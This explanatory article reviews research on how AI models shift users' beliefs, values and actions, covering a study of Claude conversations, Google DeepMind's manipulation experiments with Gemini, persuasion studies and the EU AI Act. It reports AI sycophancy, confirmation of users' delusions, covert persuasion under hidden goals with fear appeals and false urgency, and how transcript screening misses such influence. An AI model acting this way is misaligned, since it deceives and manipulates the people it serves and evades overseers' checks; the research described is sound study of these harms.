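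If half the population moves towards "yes" and the other half moves towards "no" by the same amount, equal numbers cross in each direction and a vote would still split 50–50, even though individuals have been influenced just as much.

An effect this small is hard to find. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, an experiment that compares two groups needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

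people in each. The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With d = 0.1, n is about 1,570. Jakesch and colleagues had about 500 people per group, which was enough for the effects they found, but they would have detected a shift of 0.1 only about a third of the time. An experiment of that size could easily report no effect from an assistant that would change the result of a close referendum.

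Naaman told Science News that changing the outcome of an election might take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. If four in every hundred switched sides, an assistant would have to influence about half a million voters to change that many minds, and that rate assumes opinion was evenly divided to begin with. The issue would also have to be one that decides their vote, and the effect would have to last until election day. People who write about fracking once and then read the news for three months may well return to their earlier views.

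Whether shifts in opinion add up also depends on how many people use the same assistant. If competing products favoured different sides, their effects would partly cancel across the population, although each product's users' views would still have shifted.

### Bias in the assistants people actually use

Researchers built the slanted assistants in the opinion experiments to find out what such a tool could do. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant, which took some effort to maintain. With a single hidden instruction, GPT-3's suggestions would switch sides when a participant argued firmly for the opposite view, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Agarwal and colleagues saw similar flexibility in GPT-4o, which offered Indian suggestions once the text had an Indian context.

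An ordinary assistant may therefore follow its user's view on a disputed issue more than these experiments suggest. Consistent with this, the models Röttger and colleagues tested generally made people's existing opinions look stronger, which could make a debate seem more polarised without favouring one side. The models all tended to write confident, upbeat and educated-sounding prose.

Bhat and colleagues note that most companies claim their autocomplete avoids openly political content. They add that even models meant to be neutral have political and moral leanings, and that any assistant has to choose some examples and arguments over others. Suggestions that avoid politics can still be slanted in other ways. For *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026), researchers in Barcelona collected 20 gender-biased statements from Google's Spanish-language search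 suggestions, including one that men repress their feelings.

Much less is known about how such leanings affect users. Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contaminated Collaboration* that researchers have studied gender bias extensively in models' output, but rarely in what people write with a model's help. The models in all these experiments are also at least a year old, and a newer one may lean differently. To estimate a real product's effect, researchers would have to give people the product as it is sold, and they would probably need to look for shifts closer to 0.1 than to 0.2.

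### Could models freeze people's views in place?

Developers train language models largely on text that people write, and a growing share of that text is written with AI. Bhat and colleagues raise the possibility that this could entrench a model's biases, an effect often called value lock-in. If a model favours one view, its users' writing would shift towards that view, the next model would learn from that writing, and the cycle would repeat. Views that would otherwise have changed over a generation might then stay as they were when the first models were trained.

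A simple calculation shows what this would require. Suppose the public is evenly divided on an issue, but a model's suggestions favour one side 70% of the time. A quarter of new text comes from the model, and the rest reflects writers' views. The next model reproduces the mix of views in that text. The table shows the percentage favouring the model's side, first if writers' views never change, and then if they move a tenth of the way towards the current model's position in each round.

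| Round | Model, if writers' views never change | Model, if writers' views move | Writers, if their views move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 70.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| 2 | 51.3 | 52.8 | 52.3 |
| 3 | 50.3 | 52.4 | 52.3 |

If assistants change only what people write, the bias fades, because three-quarters of each new model's training text still comes from people who are evenly divided. If the writers' own views also shift, the model and the public both settle slightly above 52%. Lock-in therefore depends heavily on whether assistants change people's minds or only their prose, and there is little evidence that they change minds for more than a few hours.

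There is some evidence for separate parts of the loop. In the 2023 and 2026 experiments, a model's lean carried over into people's texts and their answers to a survey. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people's own judgements also became more biased. Participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. But judging faces is very different from deciding what is right, and an experiment lasting a few hundred trials can't show what happens across several generations of models.

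The calculation also leaves out most of what changes people's minds, such as wars, scandals, having children and getting new neighbours. If these influences keep pulling people back to the opinions they would otherwise have held, the two percentage points disappear. But a model that exaggerates the majority view in its training text, instead of copying it, would make the drift larger in each round.

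Developers can also break or strengthen the feedback loop by adjusting a model after it has learned from text, so its lean doesn't have to match that text. If they noticed a bias, they could correct it. They could also keep the same lean in every new model while public opinion changes, even without feedback through the training text.

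## What 1.5 million Claude conversations show about distorted beliefs, values and actions

Most of the evidence so far comes from situations that researchers set up, but Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary use. They searched about 1.5 million Claude conversations from between 12 and 19 December 2025 for ones that could distort what a user believes, values or does. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

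### The forest example

Sharma and colleagues distinguish three kinds of disempowerment: inaccurate beliefs, inauthentic value judgements, and actions at odds with one's values. They illustrate all three with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest.

An AI assistant might give this person the false belief that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Or they might know what lives in the forest but, without noticing, give in to pressure from the assistant to put the economy above nature, so that the judgement isn't their own. Or they might know the facts and want to protect the forest, but be short of time and let the assistant write their public comment, which then misstates their position.

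The first case becomes a cognitive harm if the person keeps taking facts from the assistant without checking them. The second is a value harm. The third can happen to someone whose beliefs and values are both intact.

A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so the researchers usually couldn't tell whether a judgement was authentic. They therefore mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these distortions, whether or not they did. They compare it to a doctor's control over a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about their own health. A doctor could abuse that control, but most patients aren't harmed by it.

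### How Claude rated Claude's conversations

The analysis had four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations that were hardly relevant, such as coding help, and those in which the user had harmful aims. This left 110,233, or about 7%.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for each of the three distortions as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened.
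3. Opus 4.5 wrote short descriptions of what the user and the chatbot had done.
4. A program grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. The researchers could then study patterns without reading anyone's conversation.

Opus 4.5 followed written instructions with examples. Under these instructions, the potential for distorted value judgements is mild if a user asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates and the chatbot firmly says yes. It is severe if the user tells the chatbot that they trust its moral judgement more than their own, or asks it for a verdict on their relationship at every turn for 50 messages.

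Under the rating instructions, a chatbot that only agrees with value judgements the user has already expressed does not count. Marta never asked for a verdict on her promise, and the replies only amplified her own mood, so a rater could reasonably have rated her conversation "none". The method is therefore better at finding people who openly let the chatbot make moral judgements for them than people whose judgement shifts gradually.

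To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on the three distortions and four risk factors, 350 ratings in all. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating in 74% of cases and was within one level in 96%. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". With only one human rater, we also don't know how often people would have disagreed with each other. In their check of delusional chat logs, Moore and colleagues had three people label each message and found that people agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with the model.

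In a separate test of the first step, Haiku 4.5 removed about 12% of the conversations in which Opus 4.5 would have found moderate or severe potential for distortion.

### How often distortion could have happened, and how often it seemed to

Anthropic gives the rates at each level in its summary of the study. The last column shows how often Opus 4.5 found signs of actual distortion.

| What could be distorted | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
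|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

These averages depend heavily on what people use Claude for. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, where moderate or severe potential was very rare. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, though a chart in Anthropic's summary shows a figure closer to 9.5%. The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture. A chatbot used mainly for programming would therefore have a low overall rate even if it gave very bad relationship advice.

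In conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, Claude usually agreed with something the user already thought and seldom invented anything. In severe cases it answered "CONFIRMED" to claims of surveillance or divine identity, much as ChatGPT had encouraged Torres and Brooks. Most of these conversations escalated over time.

Conversations about values mostly stayed at the same level. Users repeatedly asked "am I wrong?", and Claude judged the people in their lives, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and sometimes dividing the blame in percentages. Users rarely objected. In conversations about actions, Claude often wrote complete messages for users to send. In some, it scripted a whole courtship, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying.

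About 720 conversations showed signs of actually distorted beliefs. Some users had come to believe that they were under coordinated surveillance or that a dead person was alive and stalking them, and had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions as a result. About 270 conversations showed signs of distorted actions. Typically, the user had sent a message Claude had written, regretted it at once and told Claude so, in some cases writing "It wasn't me."

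### Why no distorted values turned up

Opus 4.5 needed some sign of a distorted value judgement in the transcript to find it, such as the user expressing regret. But someone who has adopted a new judgement doesn't regret adopting it. If Marta now thinks of her promise as pressure from her father, she has no reason to complain that the chatbot changed her mind. To express regret, she would have to return to her earlier view and say so in the same conversation.

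False beliefs are easier to find because a rater can often recognise them without the user's help. The analysis found beliefs that seemed distorted even though most of the users still held them. Detecting a distorted action usually depends on the user regretting it, but regret can come quickly when a badly judged message brings an angry reply within minutes. A person who neglects a promise may not regret it for years, or may never regret it.

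Nobody knows how well the detector for distorted values works, because the researchers found no real examples to test it on. They had a handful for the detectors for beliefs and actions. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI models that check the work of other AI systems, points out that when such a checker finds no cases, the result puts no limit on the true rate unless people have checked independently.

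Statisticians have a rule of thumb for results of zero. If a detector finds nothing in n cases and catches a share s of the real ones, the true rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below

3 / (n × s)

If a perfect detector found nothing in 1.5 million conversations, the rate would be below 1 in 500,000. If a detector that catches only one case in a hundred found nothing, the rate could be as high as 1 in 5,000, and a detector that catches no cases would put no limit on the rate.

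The detector did flag some conversations in a second data set of user-rated conversations, since Sharma and colleagues report the ratings those flagged conversations received. This data set may contain more cases, because users may be more likely to rate conversations that went wrong. But without confirmed examples to test the detector on, it is hard to know whether it flagged the right conversations.

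### From a rate to 76,000 conversations a day

To estimate the scale of the problem, Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which they consider a cautious figure given that ChatGPT alone has more than 800 million weekly users. At the rate they found for severe potential to distort beliefs, that gives

0.00076 × 100,000,000 = 76,000 conversations a day

The sample is so large that chance would move this figure by only about 4,000 either way, and the assumptions behind it matter much more.

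First, it assumes that other chatbots have the same rate as Claude did in one week of December. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ considerably, because models behave differently and attract different users.

It also assumes that the ratings are right. The rate is so low that a few false positives could make up much of it, as with OpenAI's estimate of psychosis among ChatGPT users.

Screening helps here, because most harmless conversations never reached Opus 4.5. Even so, 0.076% of the sample is only about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the screening. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated one in 200 of those that passed as severe, about half of the 1,140 would be mistakes. A check on 50 conversations cannot rule out such a small error rate. Any severe conversations that Haiku 4.5 wrongly removed would make the measured rate too low, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

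The calculation also counts conversations, not people. Someone who discusses the same imagined plot in ten conversations counts ten times, so multiplying 76,000 by 365 doesn't give the number of people affected in a year. Not all 76,000 conversations were harmful, because the rate measures only the potential for distortion. The rates for signs of actual distortion give 48,000 conversations a day for beliefs, 18,000 for actions and zero for value judgements. The zero is the least trustworthy of these three estimates.

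These totals don't measure whether users moved in the same direction. When Claude strengthens whatever each person already believes, the effects may go in different directions across a population. Its verdicts on relationships could instead push many users the same way. The phrases quoted in the summaries, such as "you must leave" and "block them", favour breaking up, but they come only from flagged conversations, so they don't establish what Claude usually advises.

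### Four factors that went with higher risk

Opus 4.5 also rated each conversation for four "amplifying factors". The researchers did not count these as disempowering in themselves but expected them to make distortion more likely:

- **Vulnerability**, such as an acute crisis or extreme isolation, was severe in about 1 in 300 conversations.
- **Attachment**, such as treating Claude as a romantic partner, was severe in 1 in 1,200.
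- **Reliance and dependency**, such as being unable to get through the day without Claude, was severe in 1 in 2,500.
- **Authority projection**, such as calling Claude "Master" and asking its permission, was severe in 1 in 3,900.

The more severe any of these factors was, the more often Opus 4.5 found potential for distortion, and the more often conversations with that potential showed signs that distortion had happened. But the same model made all the ratings from the same text, so an intense conversation may have scored high on everything. Some definitions also overlap, which accounts for part of the link between the factors and distortion. For example, telling Claude that it knows better than you is a sign of authority projection, and saying that you trust its moral judgement above your own is a sign of severe potential for distorted values.

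The ratings also contain some odd mistakes. Opus 4.5 flagged users for authority projection when they made Claude call *them* "Master", and the summaries mention code comments such as "Problem solved, my master".

### The rise from late 2024 to late 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Signs of actual distortion also rose that summer but had fallen again by the end of the period.

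The increase came soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, so the new models may have contributed. But the increase built up over several months, and a model change alone should have had most of its effect at once. People also began discussing high-risk subjects more often, but this can't explain the whole rise, because rates went up within those subjects too.

The rise may have occurred because users became more willing to tell Claude about their troubles, or because more vulnerable people started rating conversations. It could even be a side effect of better models. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 rated conversations have potential for distortion, and 400 of the others are complaints about wrong answers. If a new model stops making those mistakes and the complaints disappear, 600 rated conversations remain, of which 30 have potential for distortion. The rate has risen from 3% to 5%,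 although nobody's conversations have become riskier.

Anthropic says it can't separate these explanations. It also says that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models. If both trends are real, sycophancy can't be the only cause, and changes in who uses Claude and what they ask of it become more likely explanations.

### Why users liked these conversations

People gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to conversations in general. This was true for distorted beliefs, values and actions alike.

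When there were signs that a person's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, approval fell below average. This drop is less informative than it seems, since Opus 4.5 often flagged these conversations because the user showed regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to praise it. When a person's beliefs seemed to have been distorted, approval stayed above average, and those users had usually not noticed anything wrong.

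The higher approval doesn't prove that people prefer being disempowered. Users rated whole conversations and never saw a more careful reply for comparison. Many also had no quick way to find out that the advice was bad, whereas a programmer sees immediately when code fails. But Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject area, so complaints about code can't fully explain it.

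The pattern matters for developers who train models on such ratings, as OpenAI did before its faulty GPT-4o update. To test whether Anthropic's own training might reward disempowering replies, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer 360 artificial prompts that invited such replies, 32 times each. Picking the replies that a standard reward model scored highest did not make disempowering replies much more or less common on these prompts.

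### When following Claude's advice is reasonable

Claude may have given some users in the flagged conversations good advice. One group of summaries describes Claude telling users with complete confidence that their spouse was abusive, based only on the user's account. Some of those spouses presumably were abusive, so those users ended up with a true belief and perhaps a good reason to leave. Opus 4.5 had the same one-sided account as Claude, so it could detect unjustified confidence but could not determine whether the claim was false.

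Sharma and colleagues do not count deference as harmful in itself, and they add that people in acute danger need safety before they need help clarifying their values. Other flagged users were not obviously deferring to Claude. One group had it write complete news articles, mostly on military or political subjects, and wanted the text to get past AI detectors. In those cases, readers are more likely to be misled than the users themselves.

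Rating conversations one at a time can understate or overstate harm. Someone who asks Claude one moral question every evening for a year may get 365 "mild" ratings, even though the year as a whole would look much more serious. Someone else may ask 30 questions in one evening and then talk the matter over with a sister, whose advice never appears in the transcript.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result. A developer might choose definitions that make its product look safe, and a Claude model rating other Claude models may fail to flag advice it would also have given. The findings on approval and the rising trend are unflattering to the company, though, and the researchers published their rating instructions. The more serious problem is that outsiders can't inspect the conversations. Even the researchers relied largely on summaries, which they found were not always faithful to the transcripts.

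### Would other chatbots give similar results?

Sharma and colleagues published the instructions partly so that people could apply them to other chatbots, but nobody seems to have published a comparison yet.

The closest evidence comes from chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected from 19 people, mostly ChatGPT users. The logs include many conversations per person, so they show how a delusion developed over time. About 12% of the conversations were with GPT-5, which also flattered users and encouraged delusions. The study shows that the pattern is not unique to Claude, but not how common it is elsewhere, because every participant had reported harm. Moore and colleagues also recommend caution about any rate based on a model's labels.

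Outside researchers could estimate rates of disempowerment from public data such as WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analysed 100,000 of these conversations but did not look for disempowerment. However, WildChat ends in May 2024, before the rise that Sharma and colleagues found began.

Researchers can use simulated users to compare current products directly. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes a test in which one AI model plays a vulnerable person and talks to nine chatbots from several companies, in conversations of at most ten turns. A test this short could miss severe cases like those in the Claude study, many of which ran to dozens of exchanges and some to more than 200. A simulated user also can't show whether a real person's values would have changed.

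Even a test of the right length might not show how a chatbot behaves for the people who use it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that chatbots behaved differently in the ordinary chat window than through the programming interface that researchers often use for tests. The same model also behaved differently when the researchers tested it at different times.

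## Google DeepMind's test of manipulation on 10,101 people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments in which Google DeepMind researchers tested Google's model Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health. The researchers counted manipulative passages in Gemini's replies and also recorded what participants believed and did afterwards, which a transcript seldom shows.

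### Persuasion, manipulation and where the harm lies

Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for any attempt to change a belief or behaviour. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about their goal, gives relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up to the other person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

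A pension adviser who shows a client the fees of two funds and recommends the cheaper one is persuading rationally. An adviser who falsely claims that the offer closes tonight is manipulating the client. The researchers would call the false deadline a process harm even if the client ignores it. An outcome harm follows only if the client gives in and ends up worse off.

The researchers could not ethically cause anyone real harm, so they used proxies: the rate of manipulative cues in Gemini's replies for process harm, and changes in participants' beliefs or behaviour for outcome harm. The outcome measure counts every change, good or bad, so a shift towards a safer investment counts the same as a shift towards a riskier one.

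### Gemini with a hidden goal

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the experiment, they rated their support for a policy, divided a sum between a safe and a risky fund, or rated their preference between two food supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- **Told to manipulate:** Gemini had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use certain manipulative cues.
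- **Hidden goal only:** Gemini had the same kind of goal but no instruction to use such cues. Its instructions also prohibited deception and invented facts.
- **Cards:** participants talked to no AI and read a set of cards that favoured one side.

Conversations lasted at least five exchanges, and participants then gave their view again. Those who had started on the opposite side from Gemini or the cards counted as changed if they crossed the midpoint. Those who had started on the same side, or at exactly 50, counted as strengthened if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who began at 60 in favour had to reach 80.

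Two tasks in each experiment then tested whether people would act on their view. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and give up part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could ask to see a financial adviser and invest an extra $1 in the strategy they had chosen. In the health experiments, they could ask to consult a health adviser and trade part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented all the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and explained this at the end.

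The percentages below follow from the counts published with the study.

| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: gave money | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 49% | 42% | 17% |
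| Finance: asked for adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: strengthened view | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Gemini had the most influence on financial choices. On policy, both versions changed beliefs and won more signatures than the cards did, but the small rise in donations could be due to chance. On health, Gemini changed more minds than the cards did only when it was told to manipulate. When it had only a hidden goal, it strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. Neither version affected what people did about their health.

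Beliefs generally moved more than behaviour, and part of the behavioural effect may simply follow from the change in beliefs. The petition always matched the participant's final view, and the researchers counted signatures for the side that Gemini or the cards had favoured. When more people ended up on that side, more of them could sign for it, even if nobody had become more willing to sign a petition.

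Some of the difference between topics comes from the design. The health cards changed more minds than the cards in the other experiments, so Gemini was compared with a more persuasive alternative. This may be because the health cards looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplement. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other topics. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its built-in safeguards on medical topics made it stick closely to the information it had been given.

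The differences between countries are harder to interpret. Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In the health and policy experiments, Indian participants strengthened their views less often but were more willing to sign up or pay. However, these comparisons combine people who talked to Gemini with those who only read cards, so Indian participants may have been more willing to sign and donate whether or not Gemini had tried to persuade them. The policies and funds also differed by country.

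The experiments included neither a version of Gemini that argued openly for one side nor one that gave a balanced account. They therefore show how much more a slanted conversation influences people than slanted cards do, but not how much of that difference comes from hiding the goal.

### Three times as many cues, and almost the same effect

A language model searched Gemini's replies in the policy experiments for eight manipulative cues. These included appeals to fear or guilt, blaming a group of outsiders, false urgency, and sowing doubt about sources such as the news media. When Gemini was instructed to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one cue. When it was given only a hidden goal, 8.8% did, even though its instructions prohibited deception.

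The first version used cues more than three times as often as the second, but the two had nearly the same effect on policy views, changing the minds of 49% and 46% of those who had disagreed. That 3-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the extra cues may have had a modest effect that was too small to detect in this experiment. But both versions changed more minds than the cards did, by about 15 points or more, so Gemini's influence did not depend mainly on how often it used these cues.

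Screening transcripts for manipulation would give a misleading picture of Gemini's effect on people. Suppose a filter flags any conversation in which at least one reply contains a cue, each conversation has five replies, and cues are scattered among them at random. The filter would flag 84% of the conversations in which Gemini was told to manipulate (1 − 0.697⁵) and 37% of those in which it had only a goal (1 − 0.912⁵). The other 63% of the second group would pass as harmless, although people in that group changed sides almost as often as people in the first. Many of the flagged conversations would not have changed the person's mind. The researchers still count those attempts as process harms, but the number of attempts doesn't show how many people Gemini persuaded.

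A transcript also doesn't show the assistant's hidden goal. Each reply in favour of a policy may read like ordinary help from an assistant that finds the arguments convincing. A reader would also need the assistant's instructions to learn that it was told to argue for one side.

Participants noticed little of the manipulation. Those who discussed policy with the version told to manipulate rated it about as helpful as the other version was rated (4.24 and 4.25 out of 5). They found it slightly less balanced (3.50 against 3.70), which suggests they were a little suspicious.

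People tended to move less towards Gemini's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it blamed a group or cast doubt on sources. The researchers revised these correlations after finding an error in how they had filtered the data, and they did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. Gemini may also have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective whatever its actual effect.

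The finding that cue rates don't predict influence comes from policy conversations alone, because the researchers had checked their automatic judge only on those. In health conversations, the version told to manipulate changed the minds of 55% of opponents, compared with 41% for the other version, so instructions to manipulate can increase influence. Participants also rated the manipulative version as more knowledgeable about health, so it may have persuaded them partly by being a better conversation partner.

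The automatic judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. On a small sample, its agreement with experts was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The true cue rates could therefore be well above or below the published ones. The comparison between the two versions is more reliable because the same judge rated both.

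### Facts persuade better than psychological tactics

If manipulative cues explain little of a chatbot's influence, something else in the conversation must explain the rest. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) looked for other causes in three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, then discussed one of 707 issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told each model to persuade and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral outlook, or presenting facts and evidence.

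Models told to use facts were the most persuasive, moving opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to people's moral outlook did worse than those given the plain instruction. Giving models personal information about the participant added less than half a point. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion between all the conditions tested.

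A conversation with a model was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text by the same model. This fits Gemini's advantage over cards on policy and finance. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The more persuasive models were often less accurate. An automatic fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, judged 81% of claims accurate across all conditions. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the model was told to use facts, compared with 78% with other strategies. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

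Falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. After controlling for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that false ones persuaded people more. They also told one model to make up facts, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Plausibly, a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones and adds false ones.

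### AI against champion debaters and professional fundraisers

People can present facts too, so it matters whether a skilled person could do as well as an AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several leading AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. They did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person.

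On political issues, randomly chosen members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points compared with a chat about something else. The winners of a persuasion tournament moved it by 7.2 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, and the best persuaders could win up to £1,000.

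Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was small enough to be chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its lead when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed. It normally wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. Under the limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and tied with the coached debaters.

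This points to the volume of facts, but the limit changed length, speed and the number of claims at once. A comparison of 13 groups of human and AI persuaders provides stronger support. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. But groups that made more claims also differed in other ways, so the 89% figure isn't proof that the claims themselves persuaded people.

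Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. They felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

The AI also raised more money than human canvassers. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. The AI added 21 pence to the average donation, and the canvassers added about 7 pence. Canvassers who usually meet donors face to face may be less persuasive when typing.

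These effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that people talk to AI systems repeatedly and that nobody has tested whether the effects accumulate.

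The number of factual claims in a transcript may be a better sign of influence than manipulative cues. But a high count is not a sign of harm, because an excellent tutor's transcripts would also be full of claims.

### When accurate persuasion harms someone

A chatbot that persuades people with accurate information seems to do them a service. Costello, Pennycook and Rand used chatbot conversations to weaken conspiracy beliefs in this way, and few would say that the conversations harmed anyone.

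A chatbot can mislead people by selecting which true facts to present, as happened to the simulated user in Chandra and colleagues' model. Suppose a chatbot with a hidden goal tells a resident ten true facts in favour of a planned bypass and leaves out ten equally relevant ones against it. Because she believes the chatbot is neutral, she doesn't allow for bias as she would with a lobbyist.

The number of facts can also be a problem. With 37 checkable claims in a 14-minute conversation, the typical length, a participant has about 23 seconds for each claim, including the time to read and reply. People may accept the conclusion because there seem to be so many reasons for it, without weighing any of them. Someone who gets used to forming opinions this way has suffered a cognitive harm, even if every claim was true.

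If the resident still supported the bypass after learning the chatbot's goal and the other ten facts, she would have no complaint about the result, though she might resent the secrecy. Akbulut and colleagues took the final ratings before they explained the study to participants with a video and a quiz, so their results don't show how many people would have kept their new view afterwards.

Akbulut and colleagues define outcome harm by self-interest, which works poorly for the donation experiment. Someone who gives 50 pence to Save the Children is 50 pence worse off, but it would be odd to call this a harm if the AI's facts about the charity were accurate and the donor is still glad of the gift the next day. A more sensible test here is whether the person would endorse the change, knowing how it came about.

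### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits

The EU's AI Act does not ban persuasion by AI. Article 5(1)(a), as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter II*, prohibits a narrower practice. The German regulator, in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, breaks the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
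2. The system employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The distortion must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

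The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the prohibitions in February 2025 (Arthur Cox, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the guidelines don't require that a human intended the deception, so a system that learned to manipulate through training could fall under the ban. DLA Piper adds that the guidelines allow "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to reason and emotion but explains the system's objectives and how it works. A chatbot that argued accurately for a hidden goal would not fit that description, but it would still be legal unless it met all the conditions of the ban.

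The ban suits cases with one identifiable victim. Eugene Torres stopped taking prescribed medicine on ChatGPT's advice, and such advice can seriously injure someone. A regulator would still have to show that ChatGPT had used a manipulative or deceptive technique, but could easily explain why the harm was significant.

Small shifts across many people fit much less well. Suppose a million people discuss a referendum with a chatbot that has a hidden goal, and it changes 4% of their votes, or 40,000, as a slight push in one direction can when opinion is evenly divided. A regulator with a control group could establish the total but could not identify anyone whose vote had changed. Each of the 40,000 has lost very little, and most are probably content with their vote. If the chatbot changed only opinions and nobody acted on them, it would be hard to show that it had distorted behaviour.

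Article 5 also covers significant harm to a group, so a regulator could argue that swinging a referendum by stealth significantly harms the voters as a group. The Act's introductory text, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also mentions harms "accumulated over time", though in a passage about systems that exploit vulnerable people. The regulator would have to treat a political result as an injury, and the losing side in any vote could claim the same.

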